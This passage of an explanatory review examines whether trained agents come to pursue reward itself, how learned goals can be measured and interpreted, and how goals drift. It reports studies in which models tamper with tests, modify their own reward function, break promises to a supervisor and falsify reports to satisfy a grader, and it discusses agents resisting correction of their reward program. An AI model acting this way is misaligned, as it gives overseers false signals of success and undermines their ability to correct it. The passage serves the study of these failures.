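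Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy called current-RF (reward function) optimisation. The robot still plans, but it judges every predicted future with the scoring program it has now. A future in which it has rewritten the program and left the house untidy gets a low score, because the present program counts tidy rooms. This resembles the foresight that Turner expects of an agent that cares about tidiness, but here a designer builds it in. The remedy doesn't stop the robot from fooling the camera, which needs a separate fix. The robot may also have reason to stop its owner from correcting the program, and Everitt and colleagues count that as tampering too.

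### Which agents does each argument fit?

The two sides are partly talking about different agents. In 2023, Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* that restricts it to model-free policy gradient methods, which don't learn a model of the world to plan with. Everitt and colleagues use "RL agent" to mean any agent that optimises a reward signal, so their analysis assumes the kind of agent that Turner doubts training will produce. Cohen and colleagues likewise analyse an advanced agent that plans toward a learned goal in an unknown environment.

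Critics reply that Turner's argument covers a narrow and largely outdated class of agents. Programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, search ahead for moves with a high estimated chance of winning, so an estimate of reward guides their choices. Turner concedes that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly to maximise reward, would wirehead. But he doubts that real systems trained by reinforcement learning become more like AIXI as they improve, and he expects his main lessons to also apply to many planning agents.

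The critics also point out that model-free training can produce a policy that responds to reward as it acts. Suppose the owner rewards fetch on some days and tidying on others, without saying which. A policy that sees only the current camera image can't tell the days apart, but one that also receives its recent rewards and has a memory can learn during training to switch activities after a few unrewarded rounds. It can still switch this way after its parameters have stopped changing.

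Receiving rewards as an input isn't enough to make an agent want the reward itself. Shah and colleagues' agent received its past rewards and still followed the wrong guide. Even a robot that does switch may be using reward only as a clue to what its owner wants that day and have no interest in the remote.

| Kind of agent | How reward enters its decisions | What it does with a button it has never tried |
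|---|---|---|
| Policy that doesn't receive reward as an input | It doesn't | Has no reward-related reason to press it |
| Policy that remembers recent rewards | As evidence about which activity pays today | Depends on what it learned from those rewards |
| Planner that predicts the reward signal | As the quantity it compares between plans | Presses it if the model predicts enough reward |
| Planner that judges futures with its present reward function | Through the present function only | Leaves it alone if that function counts tidy rooms |

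We therefore can't always predict what a trained agent will do from the algorithm alone. Commenters on *Reward is not the optimization target* disagreed about which kind of policy training would favour in a capable agent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that once an agent understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so he expects training to select for reward-seeking.

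His argument is strongest when the reward is flawed. Suppose the owner presses the button whenever the floor looks clear from the sofa. A robot that tries to tidy takes 20 steps per room. A robot that predicts the owner's judgement can shove the toys under the sofa in 10 steps while she is sitting down, and tidy properly when she is walking about. It earns more reward in the same time, so training favours it. If the owner presses the button only for tidy rooms, the two robots earn the same reward, so reward alone doesn't make training favour either.

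Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a reinforcement learner, replied that an agent may adopt the task as its goal after its first few rewards and then avoid exploring anything that would change that goal. Christiano answered that this would require the reward to match the task perfectly, which is an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that even small mismatches could matter if they are always present, because an agent could almost always earn slightly more reward by working out what the person giving the rewards would rate most highly. Byrnes agreed that this holds, other things being equal, but noted that other features of training can favour a policy that earns slightly less. They did not settle how large the advantage of reward-seeking must be to outweigh those features.

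### What Turner changed his mind about

Turner argued in 2022 that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if the agent thought about reward early in training, so that reward could strengthen those thoughts. He had in mind an embodied agent that learns from scratch while a person rewards it by pressing a button. Such an agent would have no particular reason to think about reward at first, and it would already have other goals by the time it understood reward.

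By 2025, Turner no longer endorsed this argument for language models. They learn from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have a concept of reward when it starts. If a model thinks about how to earn a high reward and then earns one, training can strengthen that way of thinking. Turner also suggested that models may have learned from text that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may do the same once they regard themselves as clever AIs. He considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

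Turner's test for such an agent is to make it choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. The household robot might have to choose between a tidy room where it can hold down the button on the remote and an untidy room where the remote doesn't work. If it reliably chose the room with the working remote, it would count as a "reward optimizer" by Turner's definition, even if nothing in its network represented reward.

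Turner has turned this into a specific prediction. To prove him wrong, a published study would have to show a system choosing reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete a task wouldn't count, because Turner classes that as specification gaming. He also makes a second, stricter prediction about whether the behaviour would arise without the influence of text about badly behaved AIs.

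In support of his view, Turner cites an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gradually nudged a version of their language model Claude towards modifying its own reward function. It did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model rarely tampered when it could. Turner acknowledges that it is weaker evidence about reward-seeking in general, since a model can choose actions for the sake of reward without modifying its reward function. He also warns that a model's written reasoning can't settle whether it seeks reward, because "to get higher reward" might be a loose way of saying "to do well", a phrase copied from text about AI, or part of a plan to achieve something else.

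### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure reward-seeking without relying on a model's written reasoning. The researchers change the model's beliefs about what its grader (an automated process that scores its output) rewards, and see whether its behaviour follows. The method can distinguish between two models that behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

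Højmark and colleagues taught models what a grader prefers by training them on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of company meetings. Each set of about 4,600 documents described a world where the grader has a particular preference, such as single quotation marks in code. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so the model couldn't just copy the behaviour. Stating the preference in a prompt doesn't work well, because capable models may recognise a test and choose what they think the evaluator wants to see.

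A single changed belief turned out to be ambiguous. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents saying that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. So the researchers gave the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences, then trained a second copy of the model with the two preferences swapped. If the model shows a feature in a share *p* of its answers when the grader wants it and the rival doesn't, and in a share *q* when their preferences are swapped, the measure is

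$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader more than with the rival. Comparing log-odds instead of shares keeps a change visible when a feature is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, the measure identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

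They then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved during training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little across checkpoints. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to authorities in general.

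In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
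|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second, compared with about twice as high for the early checkpoint. The large change came from the late checkpoint becoming more honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Under the first belief, it broke its promise 87% of the time, which was close to its rate before it read any documents. A second test, in which the model could complete its task by falsifying reports, also found a small difference between the two beliefs at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

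Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems in a way that taught them to tamper with the tests that checked their code. On short programming tasks, they measured how much more often a model used a coding style when the grader preferred it than when a rival did. The average difference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that tampered with tests. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to tamper with tests.

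These results don't disprove Turner's prediction. An agent that breaks a promise in order to finish a task still finishes the task, and it isn't trying to alter the reward signal. In one hand-picked example that comes closer to his test, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but accompanying data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model chose to satisfy the grader, giving up the task for the reward, but it did not tamper with the grader.

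The definition of reward-seeking used here covers two motives. A model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may want approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training that would change that goal. Both motives would produce the same results while a grader is present. The results could differ once the grader can no longer affect the model, because a model with another goal would then have no reason to keep seeking approval.

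The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. The method also changes the model it measures, because each copy has to train on the invented documents. If some documents are more convincing than others, a model might seem to favour the grader, but that can't easily explain why the same documents affected later checkpoints more. A failure to find reward-seeking would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have recalled the documents.

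### Robots built on pretrained models

Many robot policies, including the one that learned to push a can instead of lifting it, now start from networks trained on images and text. Such a robot may already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so Turner's early argument about timing is less reassuring for it than for a maze agent that starts from random parameters. If the owner rewards the robot for floors that look clear from the sofa, training could strengthen any tendency it already has to predict what the owner will approve of.

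This doesn't mean the robot will become a reward-seeker. The network may have learned about reward from text without using that knowledge to choose movements. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they measured, and coding tasks contain unusually clear signs of what a grader checks, such as a file of tests. A robot learning to open drawers may have no such clue about how it is scored, unless it can see its owner scoring it with a remote.

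Researchers could adapt the method to test whether a robot wants the reward itself. One copy of the robot's network could learn from invented documents that its scoring program rewards sorting toys by colour while its owner wants them sorted by size, and another copy could learn the reverse. If both copies sorted the toys the way they had learned would be rewarded, and did so more reliably after reinforcement learning than before, that would be evidence of reward-seeking. If the documents made no difference, the robot might not care about its score, or the new beliefs might never have reached the part of the network that moves the arm. To tell which, the researchers would first need to show that the method works on a robot deliberately trained to seek high scores.

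## Can an agent's learned goals be identified and predicted?

The test with invented documents works when researchers already suspect what an agent is after, such as a grader's approval, but often they don't. The CoinRun agent behaved like an agent that wanted coins until researchers moved the coin. To find out what an agent pursues, researchers can offer it choices it never faced in training or examine the network that makes the choices. Predicting an agent's goals from its training history, before testing it, is harder.

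### Two objects in a maze

Brown and Young tested the preferences of their 298 maze agents and then tried to predict those preferences. Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid with randomly placed walls and a goal object, which was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent saw the maze as an image and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps. Others did the same and then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

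Every test maze contained two objects. Some objects had a new colour (green) or one of two new shapes. An agent might have to choose between a green cross and a red circle, although its training gave it no reason to prefer either.

To test whether an agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young scored each object based on the agent's choices in three-quarters of its 276 pairs, then used the scores to predict which object it would choose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.7% of the held-out pairs. So most agents had fairly consistent preferences, even about objects they had never seen.

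Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. But an agent trained on a red diamond, for example, preferred red things to diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the walls were also black.

Agents kept goals they had learned early in training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still liked blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. But when the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

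The training records suggest why. Agents often did badly for a while after their goal changed, but some did not, because they already preferred a feature of the new goal. An agent that already heads for red things will reach a red cross and earn its reward without learning anything about crosses. This resembles the blocking experiment, in which a rat that had learned to expect food after a light learned almost nothing about a sound later presented with the light.

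### Training as projection

Brown and Young's predictive model, latent policy gradients, gives each colour and shape a value. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and the agent chooses between objects according to the logistic rule. Training on a goal changes the values until the goal reaches a target value *T*. A term in the model that favours some randomness stops the value from growing forever.

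Write **v** for the list of feature values and **φ** for a list with a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for every other. If the network learns about all features equally easily, training changes the values to

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{old}} + \frac{T - \boldsymbol{\varphi}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{old}}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\varphi}\rVert^2}\,\boldsymbol{\varphi}$$

The fraction is the amount by which the goal falls short of its target, divided equally among the goal's features. Geometrically, all the lists of values that give the goal a value of *T* form a flat surface, and training moves the agent to the nearest point on it, which is called a projection.

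Suppose the target is 4 and an agent trains first on a red cross, then on a red ring.

| | Red | Blue | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| After the red ring | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The red cross starts 4 short of its target, so red and cross gain 2 each. The red ring then starts at 2, because red is already worth 2. It is only 2 short, so red and ring gain 1 each. Crosses keep their value because the second stage contains none.

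The agent now chooses between a blue cross, worth 2, and a blue ring, worth 1. Because the difference is 1, it picks the cross in 73% of the cases where it picks either, even though rings were rewarded last. If the two stages had come in the opposite order, it would have picked the ring in 73% of those cases. If the second goal had been a blue ring, which shares nothing with a red cross, rings would have gained 2 and the agent would have had no preference between the two shapes.

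Some features are more salient than others, meaning that the network learns about them more easily. The full model represents this with a matrix *S* and a list of hidden variables **w**, from which it calculates the feature values as *S***w**. Training changes the hidden variables to

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{old}} + \frac{T - \boldsymbol{\varphi}\cdot S\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\boldsymbol{\varphi}\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\boldsymbol{\varphi}$$

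Suppose shapes have a salience of 2 and colours a salience of 1. For the red cross, *S*ᵀ**φ** is 1 for red and 2 for cross, with a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5. The hidden variables therefore rise by 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 and 4/5 × 2 = 1.6. Multiplying by salience again gives values of 0.8 for red and 3.2 for cross. Doubling the salience of shape makes cross worth four times as much as red, because salience affects both how fast the hidden variable changes and how much it contributes to the value.

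After this first stage, an agent choosing between a blue cross and a red ring would pick the cross 92% of the time, compared with 50% with equal salience. Training on the red ring would then raise red to 1.44 and ring to 2.56. The agent would still prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, but only 65% of the time. Because red would have gained so little in the first stage, it would do less to block learning about rings.

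Brown and Young fitted these numbers to their data instead of assuming them. The fitted target was only about 1.4, so their model predicts weaker preferences than the example does. With that target and equal salience, the agent would pick the blue cross over the blue ring 59% of the time. The fitted matrix also links different features. In the model, training on a cross makes rings less valuable, and training on a diamond makes circles more valuable, even though no agent had trained on a circle.

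### How much does the order of training matter?

The model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with one version that ignores the order of the stages and another that uses only the last stage. The table shows the share of pairs in which each version correctly predicted which object was more popular, and its average error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, where 0 is perfect).

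| Information used | Correct direction | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages in order | 87.7% | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| All stages, ignoring order | 87.1% | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 77.3% | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| None (equal chances) | – | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last stage alone predicts much less than the whole history, so an engineer who knows only an agent's latest task is missing useful information. The order of the stages adds little, though. The percentages come from the same data used to fit the model, and they fall to 79.0% and 78.6% for the first two versions if we exclude episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

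In the example with the red cross and the red ring, a model that ignored order would give crosses and rings the same value and predict 50%. Such cases are a small part of the data, because order had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young also acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effect of order. The best evidence for including order is in the last column, where the ordered model had a clearer advantage when it predicted the results of two stages after seeing only one.

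All the agents used the same network architecture and learning algorithm. Brown and Young trained only one agent with each history, so it is unclear how much chance contributed. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, agents with the same training but different random seeds sometimes had different preferences, so even a perfect model of an average agent could be wrong about a particular one.

The model also needs a list of relevant features. Colours and shapes were enough here because the researchers placed the objects at random. But Langosco and colleagues' mouse had learned to go to a corner, which a model based only on colours and shapes could not have predicted. A household robot could learn to rely on many features that nobody would think to list.

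### Wrong goal or poor performance?

An agent may fail to reach an object because it doesn't want it or because it can't get there. To check which, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents on both the intended goal and a proxy goal, which they never used in training. When the two goals led to different places, the agents that did badly at the intended goal did well at the proxy. These agents also did well when both goals led to the same place. This is good evidence that they had learned the proxy rather than lost their skills, but the test works only if researchers guess the proxy correctly.

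*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates motivation from ability by comparing an agent's performance with the best its abilities would allow. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it makes full use of its abilities. Suppose a household robot with a weak gripper could put away eight toys in an evening if it did its best, and two by moving at random. If it puts away five, its score is (5 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 0.5. If it puts away all eight, it scores 1, even though the room is still untidy. Measuring those abilities separately is difficult, and if someone underestimates the gripper, the robot can score more than 1.

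In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it has a certain goal. They don't need to know what the agent is capable of. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. A mouse that wants cheese could have any level of competence, from choosing almost at random to always going the right way. The researchers pick the level that best fits the mouse's behaviour and compare the resulting predictions with those of a coin toss.

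If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability *p*, its goal-directedness is

$$p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) + \ln 2$$

A mouse that ignores the cheese and picks each side half the time scores 0. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. Doubling the value of cheese in the supposed goal doesn't change the score, and an agent scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

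A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that it would be easy to give such a mouse a negative score. Agents can also score higher in tasks with more decisions, so a higher score in a larger maze doesn't necessarily mean a stronger goal. If the cheese is always in the corner, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" get the same score, because they predict the same moves. The measure can show that a goal explains an agent's behaviour well, but ruling out other goals that explain it equally well requires further tests.

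*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* compares two ways of generating policies and measures how much more likely the more goal-directed one is to produce the agent's policy. Each of these measures requires deciding beforehand what goal-directed behaviour would look like, which is one reason Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any of them can be objective.

### Policies that people can read

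Researchers can sometimes read what an agent has learned directly from its policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method called SYMPOL, which trains a policy in the form of a decision tree instead of a neural network. One agent learned to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava. Its tree had rules for keeping an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and for not stepping into lava, but no rule for finding the goal.

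From this, the researchers predicted that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it did get stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. After training in varied layouts, the agent solved them, and people could still read its policy.

The decision tree shows the exact rule that got the agent stuck, because the tree is the policy itself and not an approximation of one. A choice test would have shown only that the agent got stuck. However, people can understand the rule only when the tree is small and its inputs mean something to them. A tree that used raw pixels from a household robot's camera would probably be no easier to understand than a neural network.

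### Editing what the network detects

Researchers have to work out what a neural network's internal activity means. They can look for activity that accompanies something of interest, then change that activity and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. In 2023, Mini and colleagues used this method to redirect the maze agent that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

They also recorded the network's activity in a maze with the cheese and again without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent was running made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

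Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting the cheese. The agent may therefore have ignored the cheese because it no longer detected it, while its tendency to approach cheese stayed the same. If the vector instead represented how much the agent wanted cheese, we might expect adding it to make the agent want cheese more. An edit that changes behaviour shows that the edited activity affects what the agent does, but not whether that activity represents a goal or information the agent uses to pursue one.

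The researchers also knew that they hadn't found every part of the network that responded to the cheese. Editing all 11 channels that they had found to track it redirected the agent only slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better than either.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) gives a clearer account of what attracts an agent. Its agent receives a goal location as an input and learns an internal representation of each place. When the researchers started it near the goal, it headed for the nearest area with a representation similar to the goal's, even if there was a shorter path to the goal itself. When they gave a patch of the environment the same representation as the goal, the agent often made a detour into the patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal. The agent's learned goal was therefore closer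 to reaching places that its network represented as similar to the goal than to reaching the goal its designers had specified.

### Plans inside a puzzle-solving agent

An agent may also represent the steps it will take to reach a goal. The best-studied examples come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

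Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle game. Its network runs several rounds of computation before each move, and it trained without a model of the game that it could use to search ahead. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activity. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the puzzle, which suggests that the network had computed much of this information itself.

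Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, these routes became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built 400 puzzles, each with a short route and a long one. In half of the puzzles the routes were for the agent, and in the other half they were for a box. The researchers then changed the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as used. The agent took the long route itself in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed a box along the long route in 56–81%. Random edits of a similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time.

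Taking a longer route could easily look like poor play or a liking for detours. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, which could be misread in the same way. They could predict the agent's moves about 50 steps ahead from its internal plan, and this plan improved during those first few steps. Circling gave the agent more time to compute, and training had encouraged it. Someone who watched only the agent's movements might have concluded that it had no goal yet.

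In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out part of how such a network plans. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the puzzle. In 59 of them, high activity at a square usually means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction. The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a blocked route and removes it, so another can replace it.

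When the researchers repeatedly erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. This let an agent trained on 10-by-10 puzzles solve a 40-by-40 one, which would have been unlikely if they had misunderstood what those connections did. They still couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

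These results matter for the dispute over reward-seeking because they show that an agent trained with a model-free method may still plan. The plans found so far involve boxes and routes, and nothing in these studies indicates that the agents plan to obtain reward. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different network and a different game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

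The studies also provide more evidence about how the agents pursue their goal than about which goal they learned. Pushing boxes onto targets was correct in both training and the tests, so the agents never had to choose between that goal and a proxy. A mouse that had learned to go to the corner could have an equally well-formed plan for getting there.

### Mistaken beliefs

An agent's choices depend on both its goal and its information, so even a sensible agent will go the wrong way if it is mistaken about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to separate these two influences in gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received mazes as text, was told to reach a goal square in each, and chose one move at a time.

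The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed map was rough. It typically placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but often left out walls. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been correct. The researchers conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from inaccurate information rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

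The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. About 87% of the model's moves were right for the real maze, but only about 83% were right for the decoded map. If the map accurately captured how the model represented the maze, we would expect it to explain the moves better than the real maze does. Considering several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but it also made it easier for any move to count as right. Editing the activity in one layer didn't reliably change the model's choices, so it isn't clear that the model used the information the probe found.

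Simple choice tests revealed an attraction to keys that the map did not show. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Langosco and colleagues' agent had also collected keys it didn't need, but it had earned rewards by using keys. The researchers who tested the language model suggest that it had instead learned from text that keys lead to progress in games. A robot built on such a model could have preferences that did not come from its own rewards, and a prediction based only on those rewards would miss them.

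*RoboIRS* (2026) reviews several studies that found meaningful features inside robot policies built on models of this kind and used them to change what the robot did. Its own method records a robot's internal activity during successful and failed attempts, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. While the robot works, the method then shifts its internal activity towards what the classifier associates with success, without further training.

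This could make a robot better at its task without revealing what it is trying to do. A robot that fails to open the middle drawer may have tried clumsily to open it or skilfully to open another, and a classifier trained only on success and failure groups both cases together. Researchers would need to compare equally skilful attempts at different drawers to find activity related to the robot's goal. They would then have to show that editing this activity changes which drawer the robot opens, even when it still detects both drawers correctly.

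## Should goals be fixed by the designer or left open to learning?

Even if researchers could establish exactly what the household robot pursues today, it might pursue something else next month if it keeps learning. A designer can try to prevent this by fixing the robot's goals, or can let them develop and try to guide them. Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) argue in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that both choices are risky, and that a remedy for one kind of goal change tends to make another more likely.

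### Four kinds of goal change

In motivation drift, what the agent values changes, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the agent still values the same thing but changes its mind about what that thing includes. For example, someone who thinks pets deserve protection may decide that cows are pets too.

An agent can also deliberately change its goals to make them easier to achieve, which Herd and colleagues count as wireheading. In motivation hacking, it edits the system that assigns value to outcomes. In representation hacking, it arranges what it perceives or believes so that its goals seem fulfilled. For example, an agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate them because that is easier than keeping real ones alive.

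| Kind of change | What it could look like in a robot that values toys in the toy box |
|---|---|
| Motivation drift | It comes to value holding toys, whether or not they reach the box |
| Representation drift | It learns that chess pieces are toys and clears away an unfinished game |
| Motivation hacking | It rewrites its program to give an untidy room full marks |
| Representation hacking | It holds a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera |

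### Does each remedy worsen another risk?

Herd and colleagues trace motivation drift to conditioned reinforcement, in which steps towards a goal acquire value of their own. This is how people come to pursue money, or to collect stamps instead of helping hungry neighbours. The obvious remedy is to hardwire the goal. The agent then has to work out each time whether an action leads to the goal, and the intermediate steps don't acquire value.

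But a hardwired goal still refers to concepts, and a learning agent keeps revising its concepts. Herd and colleagues give the example of an agent built to make diamonds. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms attached to four others, and the agent may misapply the definition once it learns about quarks. Human happiness is much harder to define, and an agent that starts by pleasing people in ordinary ways might conclude that forcing heroin on them works better. To prevent both problems, the designers would have to specify the goal completely by hand and keep the agent from using its intelligence to interpret it. Telling the agent to check with people before doing anything they might not like doesn't solve the problem, because the agent has to interpret that instruction too.

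This step of the argument holds for goals that depend on changing concepts, but a designer can tie a goal to a measurement instead. In Luo and colleagues' simulator, for example, learning does not change what counts as a drawer opened by 54 mm. This avoids reinterpretation but risks specification gaming, because a measurement usually leaves out part of what the owner wants. The designer could also freeze the part of the network that recognises toys, but then the robot would never learn to recognise new ones.

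Herd and colleagues suggest that people suffer less from representation drift because their goals spread by association. A Christian who helps the poor in order to reach heaven may keep helping after losing their faith, because helping has become valuable in itself. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore similarly proposes giving value to so many concepts that a change in one has little effect. Suppose the robot's liking for tidy rooms rests equally on ten concepts. If it revises one, it loses a tenth of that liking, whereas a robot with a single definition could lose all of it. The protection is weaker if the concepts change together, as they might if all ten depend on the robot's idea of a toy.

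The believer's charity and the stamp collector's hobby last for the same reason. A believer guided only by TD learning would gradually stop helping the poor, since doing so no longer predicts a reward. If the value survives, it must have become independent of the prediction that created it, which is also what happens in motivation drift. A designer who wants the charity without the hobby needs some way to control which acquired values last, and Herd and colleagues don't provide one. Their account of the believer is a hypothesis, not an experimental result.

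The link from association to wireheading is weaker. Herd and colleagues imagine a device that offers permanent ecstasy, pausing only long enough for its owner to stay alive. Someone who judged the offer by their current goals would refuse, because accepting would mean they stopped pursuing those goals. Someone who added up future rewards would accept. Association could favour accepting, since most people have enjoyed new pleasures and may have come to value the idea of a new pleasure.

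But association can also protect a goal. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes points out that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, and that someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks their effects. That person is changing their reward system to match their goals. Goals that spread by association therefore allow wireheading, but don't make it the expected outcome.

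The proposed defence against motivation hacking resembles current-RF optimisation, in that the agent judges predicted outcomes by its present goals. Herd and colleagues accept the logic but worry that predicting outcomes takes far more computation than relying on learned values. They suggest a compromise in which learned values guide the agent's thoughts and it makes full predictions only before acting. The defence would then be incomplete, because learned values would still influence which plans the agent considered.

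Fixing the goal may not prevent representation hacking, because a convincing simulation could still satisfy it. Herd and colleagues mention a proposed rule that no action should be expected to change the agent's beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the hall is tidy. If it looks, there is a 40% chance it will become certain that the hall is tidy and a 60% chance it will become certain that it isn't, so its average belief stays at 40%. The rule would forbid the robot from holding up a photograph of a tidy hall if it would mistake the photograph for the hall, because this would always raise its belief to 100%. But tidying the hall would also raise its belief to 100%, so the rule works only if the robot can distinguish changing the hall from changing the evidence about it.

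### Goals as seeds

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on OpenCog, deliberately accepts loosely defined goals. His 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes a design that was only partly implemented at the time. He proposes eight top-level goals: joy, growth, choice, continuity, novelty, human fulfilment, people's pleasure with the system itself, and self-preservation. Each system would have its own weights for these goals. The balance between growth (creating new patterns) and continuity (preserving old ones) would help determine how conservative a system was.

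Goertzel would state most of the goals in ordinary language and tell the system not to obsess over the wording. He regards them as seeds around which the system forms its own goals. Even an exact formula for novelty may take too long to calculate, so the system would develop rough approximations for different situations and pursue those instead.

The weights therefore apply to something the designer didn't write. If the household robot approximates novelty as "images I haven't seen before", a 0.3 weight on novelty becomes a 0.3 weight on watching television static. Goertzel acknowledges that a bad approximation can also discourage the agent from correcting it. Suppose the robot's approximation gives its evening a novelty score of 0.95 out of 1, when the exact formula would give 0.2. By its own estimate, the robot can gain at most 0.05 from finding something more novel, so it has little reason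 to look for a better approximation.

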